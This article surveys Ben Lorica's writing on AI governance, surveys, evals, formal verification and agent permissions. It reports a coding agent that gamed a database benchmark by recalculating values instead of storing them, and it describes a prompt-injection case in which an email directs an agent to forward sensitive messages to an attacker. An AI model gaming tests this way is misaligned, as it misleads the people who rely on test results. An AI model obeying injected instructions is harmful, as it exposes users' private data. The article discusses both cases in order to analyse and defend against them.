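# Ben Lorica and Gradient Flow on AI governance and responsible AI in practice

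## Ben Lorica's career and his surveys of how companies govern AI

Ben Lorica is a data scientist, editor and conference organiser who writes about how companies build and govern AI systems. He edits Gradient Flow, a newsletter on data and AI, and hosts the podcast The Data Exchange.

Much of Lorica's work concerns AI governance, meaning the policies, roles, checks and records an organisation uses to decide how its people may use AI and who is responsible for it. Governance matters most once a system is in production, when customers or staff use it outside a trial. Teams can check a system with evaluations (evals), which are repeatable tests against a stated standard. Lorica also writes about agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools. He also covers the choice between open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and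 run on their own machines, and closed models, which are available only through the maker's service.

### From O'Reilly to Gradient Flow

Before he wrote about AI, Lorica applied statistics and data mining to direct marketing, market research and financial engineering, and worked at an investment management company and several internet startups, according to the biography attached to his September 2018 keynote in New York, *Managing risk in machine learning* (Lorica, 2018). By then he was chief data scientist at O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that also ran training and conferences. He chaired the programmes of its Strata Data and AI conferences and hosted its podcast, the O'Reilly Data Show. He interviewed a practitioner about security on the podcast in *Building machine learning solutions that can withstand adversarial attacks* (Lorica, 2017).

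Lorica now co-chairs the AI Conference and the Agent Conference and oversees AI content at the Linux Foundation, according to Gradient Flow's *Disclosure*, last updated in August 2026. He has also served on the McKinsey Technology Council and on a generative AI task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. A newer site, which Gradient Flow's *Ethics.dev* describes as a sister publication, tracks AI's effects on safety, jobs, regulation and the economy.

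Gradient Flow's sources of income are relevant to judging what it publishes. The newsletter asks readers for support, and companies pay it for research, including the governance survey below. It also draws material from, and so publicises, the AI Conference, which Lorica helps run. One recent issue in Gradient Flow's *Newsletter* archive opens with a story told on stage there. Lorica has advised many technology companies, as well as the AI law firm Luminos.Law. He tends to declare such ties. In Practical AI's *AI adoption in the enterprise*, a 2019 podcast interview, he mentioned that he advised the software company Databricks while praising one of its tools. Readers may still want to check who sells the kinds of product he recommends.

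### The O'Reilly surveys

Lorica began surveying companies about AI before most of them used it much. In *4 things business leaders should know as they explore AI* (2018), Lorica and his O'Reilly colleague Mike Loukides reported a survey on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. *What We're Learning About Deep Learning* (McKendrick, 2018) reports that 28% of the survey's 3,300 respondents were using the technique. Asked what held them back, 20% named a lack of skilled people, 9% computing power and 8% data. The obstacles listed in O'Reilly's *New O'Reilly Survey Results Shed Light on Artificial Intelligence Skills Gap* (2018) also include company culture and the accuracy of models, but not fairness, privacy or security.

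The two men took up risk in a separate article. Security, Lorica and Loukides argued, gets lip service and then drops out of view when deadlines tighten. They described four kinds of attack on machine learning:

- poisoning, which corrupts the training data;
- evasion, which uses crafted inputs to make a model misclassify what it is given;
- impersonation, which fools a model about who or what is in front of it;
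- inversion, which probes a model to learn how it works or to extract private data.

Most of the remedies they proposed came from ordinary software practice: auditing who can access which data, monitoring for odd behaviour, hiring people to attack the system, and including security experts on the team from the start. Because a company might run thousands of models, they wanted much of this work automated, with humans making the final decisions. The article draws on incidents and laboratory results but has no survey data, so its claim that companies neglect security was, at that point, an informed impression.

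A larger survey in June 2018, which Lorica cited in his keynote that autumn, covered risk and drew more than 11,400 respondents. According to BigDATAwire's *It's Still Early Days for Machine Learning Adoption* (2018), 49% were exploring machine learning with nothing in production, 36% had had models in production for two to five years, and 15% for longer. Respondents also reported what was on their checklist when they built a model: explainability and transparency (65%), compliance (48%), users' control over data and models (45%), privacy (43%), and fairness and bias (40%). Checking was more common among companies with long practice, where 54% checked for fairness and bias and 53% for privacy, according to Lorica and Nathan (2018) in *5 findings from O'Reilly's machine learning adoption survey companies should know*. They expected the overall numbers to rise as training materials spread and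 European privacy law took hold.

O'Reilly had surveyed people who attended its conferences or read its material, so adoption in the wider economy was probably lower, as BigDATAwire pointed out. In August 2018 Lorica took the near-even split to mean that companies were "very early in the machine learning adoption cycle". But in *Becoming a machine learning company means investing in foundational technologies*, published the following May, Lorica (2019) cited the same survey as evidence of strong engagement, since 51% had models in production.

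Another survey, from late 2018, covered security. Lorica and Nathan (2019) reported the results in *AI Adoption in the Enterprise*, and Alsop (2019) relayed the findings on risk in *Major security, privacy and ethical blind spots in AI development*. Some 73% of respondents did not check for security vulnerabilities while building models, 59% did not consider fairness or ethics, and only 35% checked for privacy problems. One in six checked for no risks at all. In *Three surveys of AI adoption reveal key advice from more mature practices*, Lorica and Nathan conceded that the sample "drew from the initiated", with 81% at organisations already using AI. That figure includes the 54% of respondents whose organisations were still evaluating AI or testing a concept. The other 27% had projects earning revenue.

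From this Lorica drew a practical conclusion. Companies manage data as an asset, with catalogues and access rules, and he argued in 2019 that they would have to manage models the same way. Lorica listed what that takes:

- a record of who may read or change each model;
- a catalogue showing when the company trained, tested and deployed it;
- the documents an auditor would need;
- a system that shows who approved the release, who receives the alerts and who is responsible;
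- a dashboard for each group with a stake in the model.

Most of what he later wrote about governance builds on this list.

Fairness checks do not appear to have spread much between 2018 and 2021, as had been expected. In 2018, 54% of experienced companies checked for fairness and bias. O'Reilly repeated the adoption survey in 2021, without Lorica's name on it, and CIO Dive reported that 52% of companies with mature AI practices did so. The samples differ, and the definitions of maturity probably do too.

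### The 2025 AI Governance Survey

By 2025 the technology had changed to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, and Lorica was running surveys under his own brand, Gradient Flow. Its *2025 AI Governance Survey* questioned 351 people online. The report dates the survey to 14 February to 29 May, while the sponsor's press release gives April and May. Gradient Flow recruited respondents through its own newsletter, the sponsor's newsletter, industry partners and online advertising. Nine in ten worked for organisations with operations in the United States, and 43% were what the report calls technical leaders, from engineering managers up to chief officers. After the opening questions, the analysis excludes people whose organisations had no active interest in generative AI, leaving 316 respondents.

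Only 30% of organisations had generative AI in production, and 13% had several systems running, while another 61% were evaluating or experimenting. Rules were much more common than deployments. Of the organisations surveyed, 75% had a policy on acceptable uses of AI, 59% had a role or office for AI governance, and 54% had a written plan for responding to AI incidents such as data leaks or biased output. In addition, 48% monitored AI systems in production and 45% had a process for evaluating the risks of AI projects, but only 16% had tools for reporting AI incidents.

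Answers varied a good deal with the size of the company.

| Share of respondents reporting | Small (up to 500 staff) | Medium (501–5,000) | Large (over 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI usage policy | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| Governance role or office | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| Annual training on safe AI | 41% | 79% | 59% |
| AI incident playbook | 36% | 62% | 51% |
| Process for following new regulation | 51% | 70% | 72% |

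Gradient Flow writes that a dedicated governance role becomes more likely as organisations grow, but the table supports a narrower claim. Small firms trail on every row, while medium-sized firms match or beat large ones on nearly all of them. Only about ninety respondents came from large firms, and even in a random sample of that size a percentage could be off by ten points, so the gap between medium and large firms on playbooks may be chance. Small firms trail by too much on policies and governance roles for chance to explain it.

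Knowledge of the rules was limited across all groups. The best-known framework was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, but only 30% of respondents said their development teams had received education on it. State consumer privacy laws came next at 29%. The NIST figure was higher among technical leaders, at 40%. At small companies, familiarity with most major standards was around 14%, though they led on deepfake law with 26%.

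When asked what stood in the way of better governance, 45% of all respondents and 56% of technical leaders chose the priority given to speed to market. Budget (34%) and lack of knowledge (33%) followed. The report describes this as nearly half of teams admitting that they put speed before safety. In *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from the survey's sponsor, Pacific AI, chief executive David Talby goes further, saying that organisations which ignore the gap are "playing with fire and they know it". The survey question supports neither reading, because an engineering manager who names speed as an obstacle may well be complaining about someone else's decision.

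The monitoring figure is also hard to interpret. In the survey, 48% of respondents said they monitor AI in production but only 30% said they have generative AI there, so some must have been thinking of older machine-learning systems or answering loosely. Firms with nothing in production have nothing to monitor, so the figure cannot mean that half of all working systems go unmonitored. The report also gives inconsistent figures for small firms, 9% in its key findings and 29% in its conclusion.

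Gradient Flow concedes that a yes-or-no question doesn't measure quality, and adds that, anecdotally, very few organisations have a thorough incident plan. Asked directly, 62% of technical leaders said their organisation trained employees every year in the safe development and use of AI. But when the survey asked which governance practices they had adopted, only 8% of technical leaders reported regular AI literacy training. The two questions are not identical, but it is hard to believe that this explains such a large gap. Many people probably say yes when asked directly about a good practice but would struggle to describe it. If so, the 75% and 54% figures are upper limits on how many organisations follow their policies and plans.

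The survey's sponsor, Pacific AI, sells governance tools, audits and certification, and its press release offers a free set of policies to address the gaps the survey found. Lorica had cited Talby's work on failing models in the notes to the 2018 keynote, and the two presented the survey results together in *2025 AI Governance Survey*, an episode of The Data Exchange. The report names the sponsor and points to a statement of editorial independence, and nothing suggests that anyone altered the numbers. The sponsor's interest is more likely to have affected the framing, which presents every shortfall as a vulnerability. The recruiting, however, probably made governance look more common than it is, since people who read newsletters about AI governance are more likely than most to work at organizations that practice it.

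Figures from other sources give a rough check. *AI governance becomes board mandate* (Estrada, 2025) reports a survey of Fortune 500 executives by Sedgwick, a risk and claims company, in which 70% said they had an AI risk committee and 41% a dedicated governance team, but only 14% said they were fully ready to deploy AI. This is the same pattern of governance structures being in place before companies are ready, and the survey again comes from a firm whose business is risk. Stanford HAI's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) puts organisational adoption of AI at 88%. That is far above Gradient Flow's 30%, but adoption can include much that falls short of generative AI in production. The Index also reports that the use of agents was in single digits across nearly all business functions, and that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362. The rise in incidents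 fits the worry that controls lag behind use, although wider use and better reporting would also increase the count.

The weakest part of the survey report is its advice. Gradient Flow states that the most successful organisations, those with several systems in production, have built monitoring and incident response into their engineering, and that automated checks can speed up deployment. This is a reasonable judgement by Lorica, but the survey did not test it. The report breaks its results down by job and company size, never by number of deployments, and only about 46 of the 351 respondents (13%) worked at organisations with several systems in production.

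### Regulation and the committee problem

Lorica's view of regulation starts from the split between Europe and the United States. In Gradient Flow's *How to future-proof your AI governance strategy*, he writes that European regulators have gone "all-in on prescriptive oversight" with the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk, while the United States regulates more loosely, sector by sector. A company operating in both places has to satisfy two mismatched systems.

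Lorica argues that firms should go beyond compliance checklists by making product teams clearly responsible for ethical outcomes and by opening their models to serious outside audits. He wants governments to agree on a small core of shared measures covering bias, transparency and safety. His main example is the drug company AstraZeneca, which combines independent audits with a ranking of systems by risk, so that a chatbot suggesting drug doses gets far more scrutiny than an internal search tool. The example shows that a large company can organise itself this way, but Lorica does not report what problems the audits found.

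Pacific AI sells outside audits, and the same newsletter issue directs readers to the survey that Pacific AI paid for. But Lorica had shared the idea before that sponsorship. In Gradient Flow's *Managing risk in machine learning*, the notes to his 2018 keynote, he passed on a proposal from the Future of Privacy Forum and the data company Immuta for validators independent of the team that built a model.

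The shared measures are harder to argue for. The survey gives them some support, because if fewer than a third of respondents report team education on the best-known American framework, a dozen national ones will fare worse. But Lorica told the 2018 audience that no single procedure for fairness works in every case, and a common measure of bias would need something close to one. Stanford HAI adds that improving a system in one respect, such as safety, can make it worse in another, such as accuracy, so governments would have to agree on trade-offs as well as measures. Governments have been moving away from common rules. In 2025 the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect while the United States turned towards deregulation, and Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law.

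In the April 2026 episode *Why Your AI Committee Might Be Your Biggest AI Problem*, Lorica talked with the venture investor Evangelos Simoudis about how large firms organise their AI work. According to the episode's description, the two highlighted friction between governance committees at the top and "shadow IT" from below, meaning tools that staff adopt without official approval. The description doesn't attribute this diagnosis, or the title's criticism of committees, to either man individually. Lorica had earlier expressed sympathy for the bottom-up approach to at least one technology, software that automates repetitive office tasks. He told Practical AI in 2019 that it was a mistake to think such projects would be directed from above, because front-line workers know which tasks are repetitive.

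*Key Takeaways from the AI Governance Roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit*, from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes similar friction between governance and speed. Participants consistently named speed as a main source of friction and saw long approval cycles as a barrier to adoption, whereas Gradient Flow's respondents had said that the rush to market obstructs governance. Several participants added that some tools slip through without review. Staff may be working around slow committees, or they may not know the rules, which participants said their companies had communicated unevenly.

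## What passing a test shows about an AI system

### Fairness measures and independent validators

Lorica's 2018 keynote explained why no standard procedure can certify a machine-learning model as fair. He had classifiers in mind, models that sort people into categories such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. Researchers had by then proposed many mathematical definitions of a fair classifier. In the notes to the talk, Gradient Flow follows a review from Stanford that groups them into three families:

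- Anti-classification: the model does not use protected attributes such as age, sex or ethnicity, or proxies for them. A postcode, for example, can act as a proxy for ethnicity.
- Classification parity: some standard measure of performance is the same in every group. One such measure is the false positive rate, the share of people without the trait in question whom the model wrongly flags.
- Calibration: a score means the same thing in every group. If the model gives people a 0.8 risk of default, about 80% of them should default, whichever group they belong to.

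A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose a lender scores 100 people in each of two groups for their risk of default. Everyone gets either 0.8 or 0.2, the scores are calibrated, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.5.

| | Score 0.8 (refused) | Score 0.2 (accepted) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 people: 40 would default, 10 would repay | 50 people: 10 would default, 40 would repay | 10 of 50, or 20% |
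| Group B | 20 people: 16 would default, 4 would repay | 80 people: 16 would default, 64 would repay | 4 of 68, or about 6% |

The lender wrongly refuses 20% of the good borrowers in group A and only 6% of those in group B, even though a given score means the same risk of default in both groups. The rates differ because defaults are more common in group A (50 people against 32). To bring group A's rate down to 6%, the lender would have to accept about 35 of the 50 group A applicants who scored 0.8, while still refusing everyone in group B with that score. A lender committed to anti-classification could not make this correction, because it would have to ignore each applicant's group.

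Lorica added that fairness depends on the field and the setting, and that it must also be judged over time, as researchers at Berkeley had pointed out. A lending rule might look fair at first and still leave a group worse off if many of the people it accepts later default and damage their credit standing. He concluded that nothing could give an algorithm a "clean bill of health". That seems right, but a company can still choose a measure that suits its case, defend the choice and test the model against it. A pass then means that the model met that measure on the data used in the test.

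Since no formula settles the matter, Lorica wanted data scientists who could question the data to judge it with experts in the field concerned. He followed the Future of Privacy Forum and Immuta in recommending independent validators, who would be data scientists assessing a model's explainability, privacy and fairness. Andrew Burt, a co-author of that proposal and then Immuta's chief privacy officer, gave more detail in an interview that Gradient Flow published. He wanted successive "lines of defense", with different reviewers at the building, validation and audit stages. Each line would include the people responsible for the data, compliance staff, data scientists and experts in the subject. Burt also wanted companies to decide in advance what would count as a failure, how they would correct it and how they would pull the model from production.

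Independent validators have less reason than the builders to approve a model too easily. But they can be independent and still not know which measure of fairness to apply, and if the company has given everyone the wrong one, they will apply it too.

### The case against relying on evals

Lorica made a broader argument in Gradient Flow's *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common*, an issue from the summer of 2026. By then he was writing about chatbots and agents, and his claim was that a system can pass its evals without being safe to run. The argument has four steps:

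1. Companies evaluate AI systems for accuracy, reliability and speed. They also use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail, to see how it holds up under attack.
2. What gets companies into trouble after launch is legal, regulatory and reputational harm that arises in everyday use.
3. The systems behind the year's lawsuits and rulings had already passed whatever evals their makers ran.
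4. Passing such tests is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe in production.

Lorica supports this with three legal cases. In the best documented, Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in San Francisco on 1 July 2026, according to a Reuters report in DZRH News' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fueled delusions, led to self-harm* (2026). He claims that conversations with ChatGPT turned a manic episode into a delusion lasting weeks and pushed him to attempt suicide. Lorica singles out the allegation that ChatGPT used Lines's disclosed bipolar diagnosis to keep him engaged. Canadian Lawyer's *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* also reports this allegation.

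But Lorica exaggerates when he describes the suit as "built entirely around a session memory feature". Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations representing Lines, lists seven causes of action on its page *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, including product liability, negligence and breaches of California's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint challenges the design of the whole product, alleging that it fosters emotional dependence. The page records no ruling on these allegations.

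In the Workday case, a federal court allowed a discrimination suit against the software company to go forward, so vendors, as well as the employers that buy their products, may have to answer such claims. The suit alleges that Workday's hiring software used medical leave and other proxies to screen out an older applicant with a disability. The court did not decide whether the software discriminated. The German court, by contrast, held a company responsible when its chatbot invented a doctor's medical credentials, reasoning that a chatbot's statements are the company's own and not a third party's. Gradient Flow gives each ruling one sentence, without a case name or a date, which is thin support for a legal claim and leaves open whether either ruling still stands.

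Even if Lorica has all three cases right, the third step of his argument is a guess. He gives no evidence about which tests OpenAI, Workday or the German company ran, or whether their systems passed. But in the OpenAI case, the plaintiff's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say the company's own research had shown that its product could increase loneliness and isolation. If that is true, OpenAI already knew about a serious risk, and more testing would not have helped unless the company acted on the results.

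Lorica also writes that neither a red team nor a bias checklist is built to catch failures like these. For red teaming, that depends on the definition. LuminosAI's *A Practical Guide to AI Evals* defines it narrowly, as simulating adversaries who try to break a model's safety protections. A team that does only this won't test how a model responds to a man in a manic episode, but a red team can also play a vulnerable user. Comparing rejection rates by age and disability is an ordinary bias test, and checking a chatbot's claims about a doctor is an ordinary accuracy test. The cases are better evidence that companies test for the wrong things, or ignore what they find, than that testing cannot catch such failures.

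In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, the researcher Anka Reuel points out that people draw different claims from the same test results, such as that a model can serve as a calculator or that it is intelligent. Each claim needs its own justification, starting with whether the test covered all the relevant cases. A high accuracy score may justify a claim about accuracy, but a company needs other evidence before it can say that its chatbot is safe for people who are ill.

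### Splitting a risk into specific questions

The remedy Lorica recommends again comes from Burt, who now runs LuminosAI, a company that sells AI risk testing. The two have continued to talk on Lorica's podcast, in episodes such as *From Preparation to Recovery*, on responding to AI incidents, and *Why Legal Hurdles Are the Biggest Barrier to AI Adoption*. The summer issue does not mention that Lorica has advised Luminos.Law, a law firm Burt co-founded.

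To check thousands of outputs, companies often use a second AI model as a judge and give it one broad question, such as whether an answer is biased. In *Companies Aren't Getting AI Governance Wrong. They're Building the Wrong AI Evals*, Burt (2026) objects that this is really many questions, because bias may lie in explicit language, tone, stereotypes or what an answer leaves out. A judge that has to weigh all of these at once will miss real problems and flag harmless outputs, so engineers waste time on false alarms while the governance team thinks it has covered the risk.

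Luminos calls its alternative "high-dimensional" evaluation. Lorica explains it with the example of an advertisement. The usual eval has a model judge whether the ad is manipulative. A high-dimensional eval checks separately for particular tactics, such as a fake countdown timer, a hidden renewal fee or a bait-and-switch price. It might find false urgency and a hidden fee but no bait and switch, and a product team can act on that result. The evaluator must also show its analysis for each verdict.

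Luminos runs the questions on more than one model because models differ in how readily they flag a problem. Lorica writes that Claude tends to flag too much while others flag too little, and that a prompt that works well on one model can fail on another. The standards should come from legal, privacy and compliance experts, so that engineers don't have to guess what a regulator will care about. Lorica wants testing to continue after launch, with someone clearly responsible for it, because models and laws change.

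Lorica concedes that the Luminos whitepaper contains no controlled study showing that the method beats simpler evals. He calls the case "structural" and finds it convincing anyway. Burt goes further and says the method reduces both false positives and false negatives. He cites thousands of hours of work by his staff, but he also writes that a startup cannot publish its proprietary techniques, which makes the claim hard to check. LuminosAI tells customers, "We tell you what to test for. Then we test it," so it has an interest in persuading companies that their current tests are inadequate.

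The structural case is weaker on false alarms than Lorica acknowledges. Suppose an eval uses ten specific questions to check a harmless ad, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Splitting a broad question into specific ones helps only if the specific ones are much more reliable. They may well be, since "is there a countdown timer, and is the deadline real?" is easier to answer than "is this manipulative?" Adding models also increases false alarms if one model's flag is enough to fail an ad. If a majority has to agree, the gain depends on the models making different mistakes.

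A fixed list of tactics can also miss a new one. hamel.dev's independent guide *AI Evals* also favours specific tests, but builds them from failures seen in real use. For an agent that cancels orders, the tests might check whether it picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. These tests have to cover both the model and its harness, the software around it, because the model alone has no access to the orders. A sensible company would consult lawyers about the harms a regulator would punish and use its own records to find the ones nobody predicted.

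An experiment could settle much of this. Lawyers could label a few hundred ads by hand. A tester could then run the broad question and the specific ones on them and count the misses and false alarms of each.

### The database that did not store its data

Specific tests can still be the wrong ones. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (3 November 2026), Lorica retold a story from a talk by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A coding agent had made a database about six times faster by no longer storing the data.

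*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stoica's group, describes the original experiment. The researchers were using AI agents to write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. They chose this kind of program partly because it is easy to check that a read returns whatever the user last wrote. They thought this would leave an agent no room to fake improvements.

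After about twelve rounds without progress, one run reported a sixfold jump in speed. A human reviewer found this surprising, read the code and discovered a random-number generator in the part that handled reads. The benchmark used a fixed formula to make each value from its key and a small seed. The agent had worked this out, so its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark read it. Every answer matched, so the program passed. The researchers then added hidden randomness to the test values so that no program could recalculate them, and introduced checks such as restarting the database.

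In a later paper, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, the group uses the episode to explain why tests fail. A tester accepts a program if it meets the written requirements under the conditions that the test assumes. What people care about is whether it does what they want in the real world. The paper calls the difference between what people want and what they wrote down the *requirement gap*. The *model gap* is the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones. ("Model" here means a picture of the operating environment, not an AI model.)

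Lorica follows the paper in identifying two gaps in the database story: nobody had written that the system must store whatever users supply, and the test values were predictable. The second point is clearly right, but the first is debatable because Liu and colleagues did have a rule that a read must return the last value written. A program that can only reproduce predictable values breaks that rule when a user saves something unpredictable, such as a photograph.

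Another of their runs shows the requirement gap more clearly. They gave an agent a memory budget of 8 GB, and it built a database that used all 8 GB while idle and crashed within the first thirty seconds of testing. The human author had assumed any reasonable engineer would leave some room. Once the specification asked for headroom, the same agent left about 15%.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed for systems in a changing world. People often discover what they want only when they see something go wrong. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out a four-figure one.

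Lorica thinks having more AI agents review the work may catch some mistakes, but he warns that a second agent reading the same incomplete requirements may miss the same thing. In the experiment, though, Liu and colleagues added an auditing agent that looks for cheating and writes new tests when it finds some, and their system then produced databases that beat the best existing product on all 18 specifications they tried. Still, a person caught the sixfold trick because they knew what a database is for, the kind of knowledge Burt wanted from the subject experts on his review teams in 2018.

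Lorica mostly advises checking the test as well as the system. When an AI turns instructions into software or rules, he would have it list the assumptions it added and have experts confirm that the rules match the intention. He would test under realistic conditions, much as a company making medical devices for patients to use cannot rely on trials with trained nurses. He would also hide some test cases from the agent doing the building. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) also recommends hiding the tests from the builder, but its framework leaves the requirement and model gaps to human approval and evidence from live use, since verification cannot close them.

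### What a proof adds to a test

A week later, Lorica's *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. It drew on his October podcast interview with Leo de Moura, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026). De Moura, an authority on formal verification and an advocate for it, created Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. He is a scientist at Amazon's cloud business and chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean.

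A test runs a program on selected inputs. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* argues that a finite set of tests cannot separate correct code from code that is merely plausible. A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, including what Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls "weird edge cases that you didn't think of testing".

Stoica's database makes the difference concrete. Write *s* for the current contents of the store, *k* for a key and *v* for a value. The requirement could then be:

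get(put(*s*, *k*, *v*), *k*) = *v*, for every *s*, *k* and *v*.

The equation means that if you save a value under a key and then ask for that key, you get the value back. The agent's program passed the tests because the equation held for the values in the benchmark. It could not have passed a proof, which requires the equation to hold for every value, including ones that no formula can predict. But a database that lost everything in a power cut could still satisfy the equation, because the equation covers only a read that directly follows a write. To rule that out, someone has to think of power cuts and write down what should happen.

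Users also have to trust the checker. De Moura responds that although Lean is large, a small core called the kernel checks proofs, and people can also export a proof and run it through separate checkers.

Formal verification has been rare in industry because writing the proofs took so much expert time. Lorica examines what happens now that AI can write many of them. His main example is lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. Its central theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and Lean rejected any change that broke the proof, so nobody had to inspect each version in detail. The proof also let the agents take risks that an engineer might have avoided. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust.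 Lorica notes that other libraries were faster still and that lean-zip used more memory.

Lean-zip also shows why the exact wording of a theorem matters. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), the slides for a March lecture in Minnesota, describes the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem itself, printed in de Moura's slides for a May lecture in Washington, applies only to data smaller than about one gigabyte. That limit is reasonable, but a user with a larger file should know about it. The theorem also doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a "compressor" that kept every file at full size could satisfy it, and only a benchmark would expose the problem.

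Lorica suggests that companies start by finding bugs rather than verifying whole applications. He cites Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who reported that a few prompts asking Claude to use formal verification tools on one of the company's software kits led to 16 proposed fixes. For a payment system, a team might then specify that money cannot disappear during a transfer and that nobody pays twice for one transaction.

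Translating an intention into a formal statement carries its own risk, and Lorica sees a parallel in mathematics. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion with the accompanying Lean version. In one step, the written proof bounds the output of an operation using four extra derivatives of the input, while the Lean version uses five, which gives a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. The paper claims that Lean has not checked the written proof, but not that the proof is wrong.

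In a simpler example from the same paper, the researchers gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Lean had verified the theorem, but the original proof was still wrong.

For most software, this mismatch would do little harm. A bank wants its payment program to work and doesn't care whether the proof follows somebody's written reasoning. The bank's harder problem is deciding what to prove. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Navier–Stokes problem long before anyone solved it, but a bank's requirements are scattered across policies, contracts and its staff's unwritten knowledge. Lorica reports that when Microsoft's researchers use AI and Lean to verify parts of the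 company's cryptographic library, AI helps construct the proofs, and human experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions.

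## Limiting what AI agents can do

Testing helps a company predict how an AI system will behave, but in August 2026 Lorica argued that serious risks build up in what the company lets the system reach. He presented Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* as an extension of his argument that passing evals doesn't make a system safe. It places the risks in permissions, inputs and presentation, and assigns each to different teams. Security and architecture teams limit what the system can touch. Data, legal and procurement teams document what went into it, including the origin of training data. Product teams have to protect the judgement of the people who read its answers. Lorica thinks these three areas are becoming a single management problem.

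He reasons that a model's permissions determine which of its capabilities it is allowed to use, so a weak model that can change any record in a company may do more harm than a strong one that can change nothing.

### Permissions, identities and approval

Prompt injection shows why permissions matter. An attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and an AI system that reads the material may follow them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that such systems do not clearly separate instructions they should trust from outside material they should only process. In the Forum's example, a stranger's email tells the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The agent can do this because it is able to send mail, whereas a chatbot with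 no tools could only give a bad answer.

Lorica concludes that companies must enforce permissions outside the model, where the wording of an email can't change them. The Forum also advises against relying on detection alone. It repeats the security writer Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these would stop the email attack. A company could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients, though each restriction would also make the agent less useful.

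Lorica wants every agent in production to have its own identity, with permissions for its task, instead of borrowing an employee's login or a shared service account. The company can then tell from its logs whether the agent or the employee made a change, and can shut the agent out without locking out a person. He would also separate permission to read from permission to write, use credentials that expire quickly, cap transactions and require approval for irreversible actions.

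Separate identities may be harder to manage than this suggests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, common identity systems are designed for predictable software and a single authenticated user or machine, but an agent may change its plan and hand work to other agents. Granting a permission for one task and revoking it afterwards is promising, but awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day.

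Lorica bases the need for these controls on how much damage an agent can do before someone stops it. If an agent only reads data, and its mistakes are minor and can be corrected in time, most of the controls are overhead. They apply once the agent can alter official records, make payments, handle regulated data or give customers unchecked answers that they will rely on.

The test is good because it accounts for time as well as access. Suppose an agent wrongly issues thirty $40 refunds an hour, and nobody notices for three days. The loss is $86,400. A limit of $500 a day would reduce it to $1,500, even if the agent made the same mistakes and staff were just as slow to notice. Lorica also says there is no third option between the two groups, which seems too strict, because damage comes in degrees and his own transaction limits let a company adjust the controls to match.

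Approval depends on the person who gives it. The Forum warns that users may ignore requests or click through them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". Checking each output also becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

### How people respond to confident advice

Lorica similarly worries about presentation, because people may accept a fluent answer that they ought to doubt. He cites a preprint without naming it, but its details match *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI advice, and chose questions that their model, Step 3.5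 Flash, almost always got wrong.

In three of the experiments, some participants also gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
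| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of answers right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Only the second experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it. When money was at stake, it was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it.

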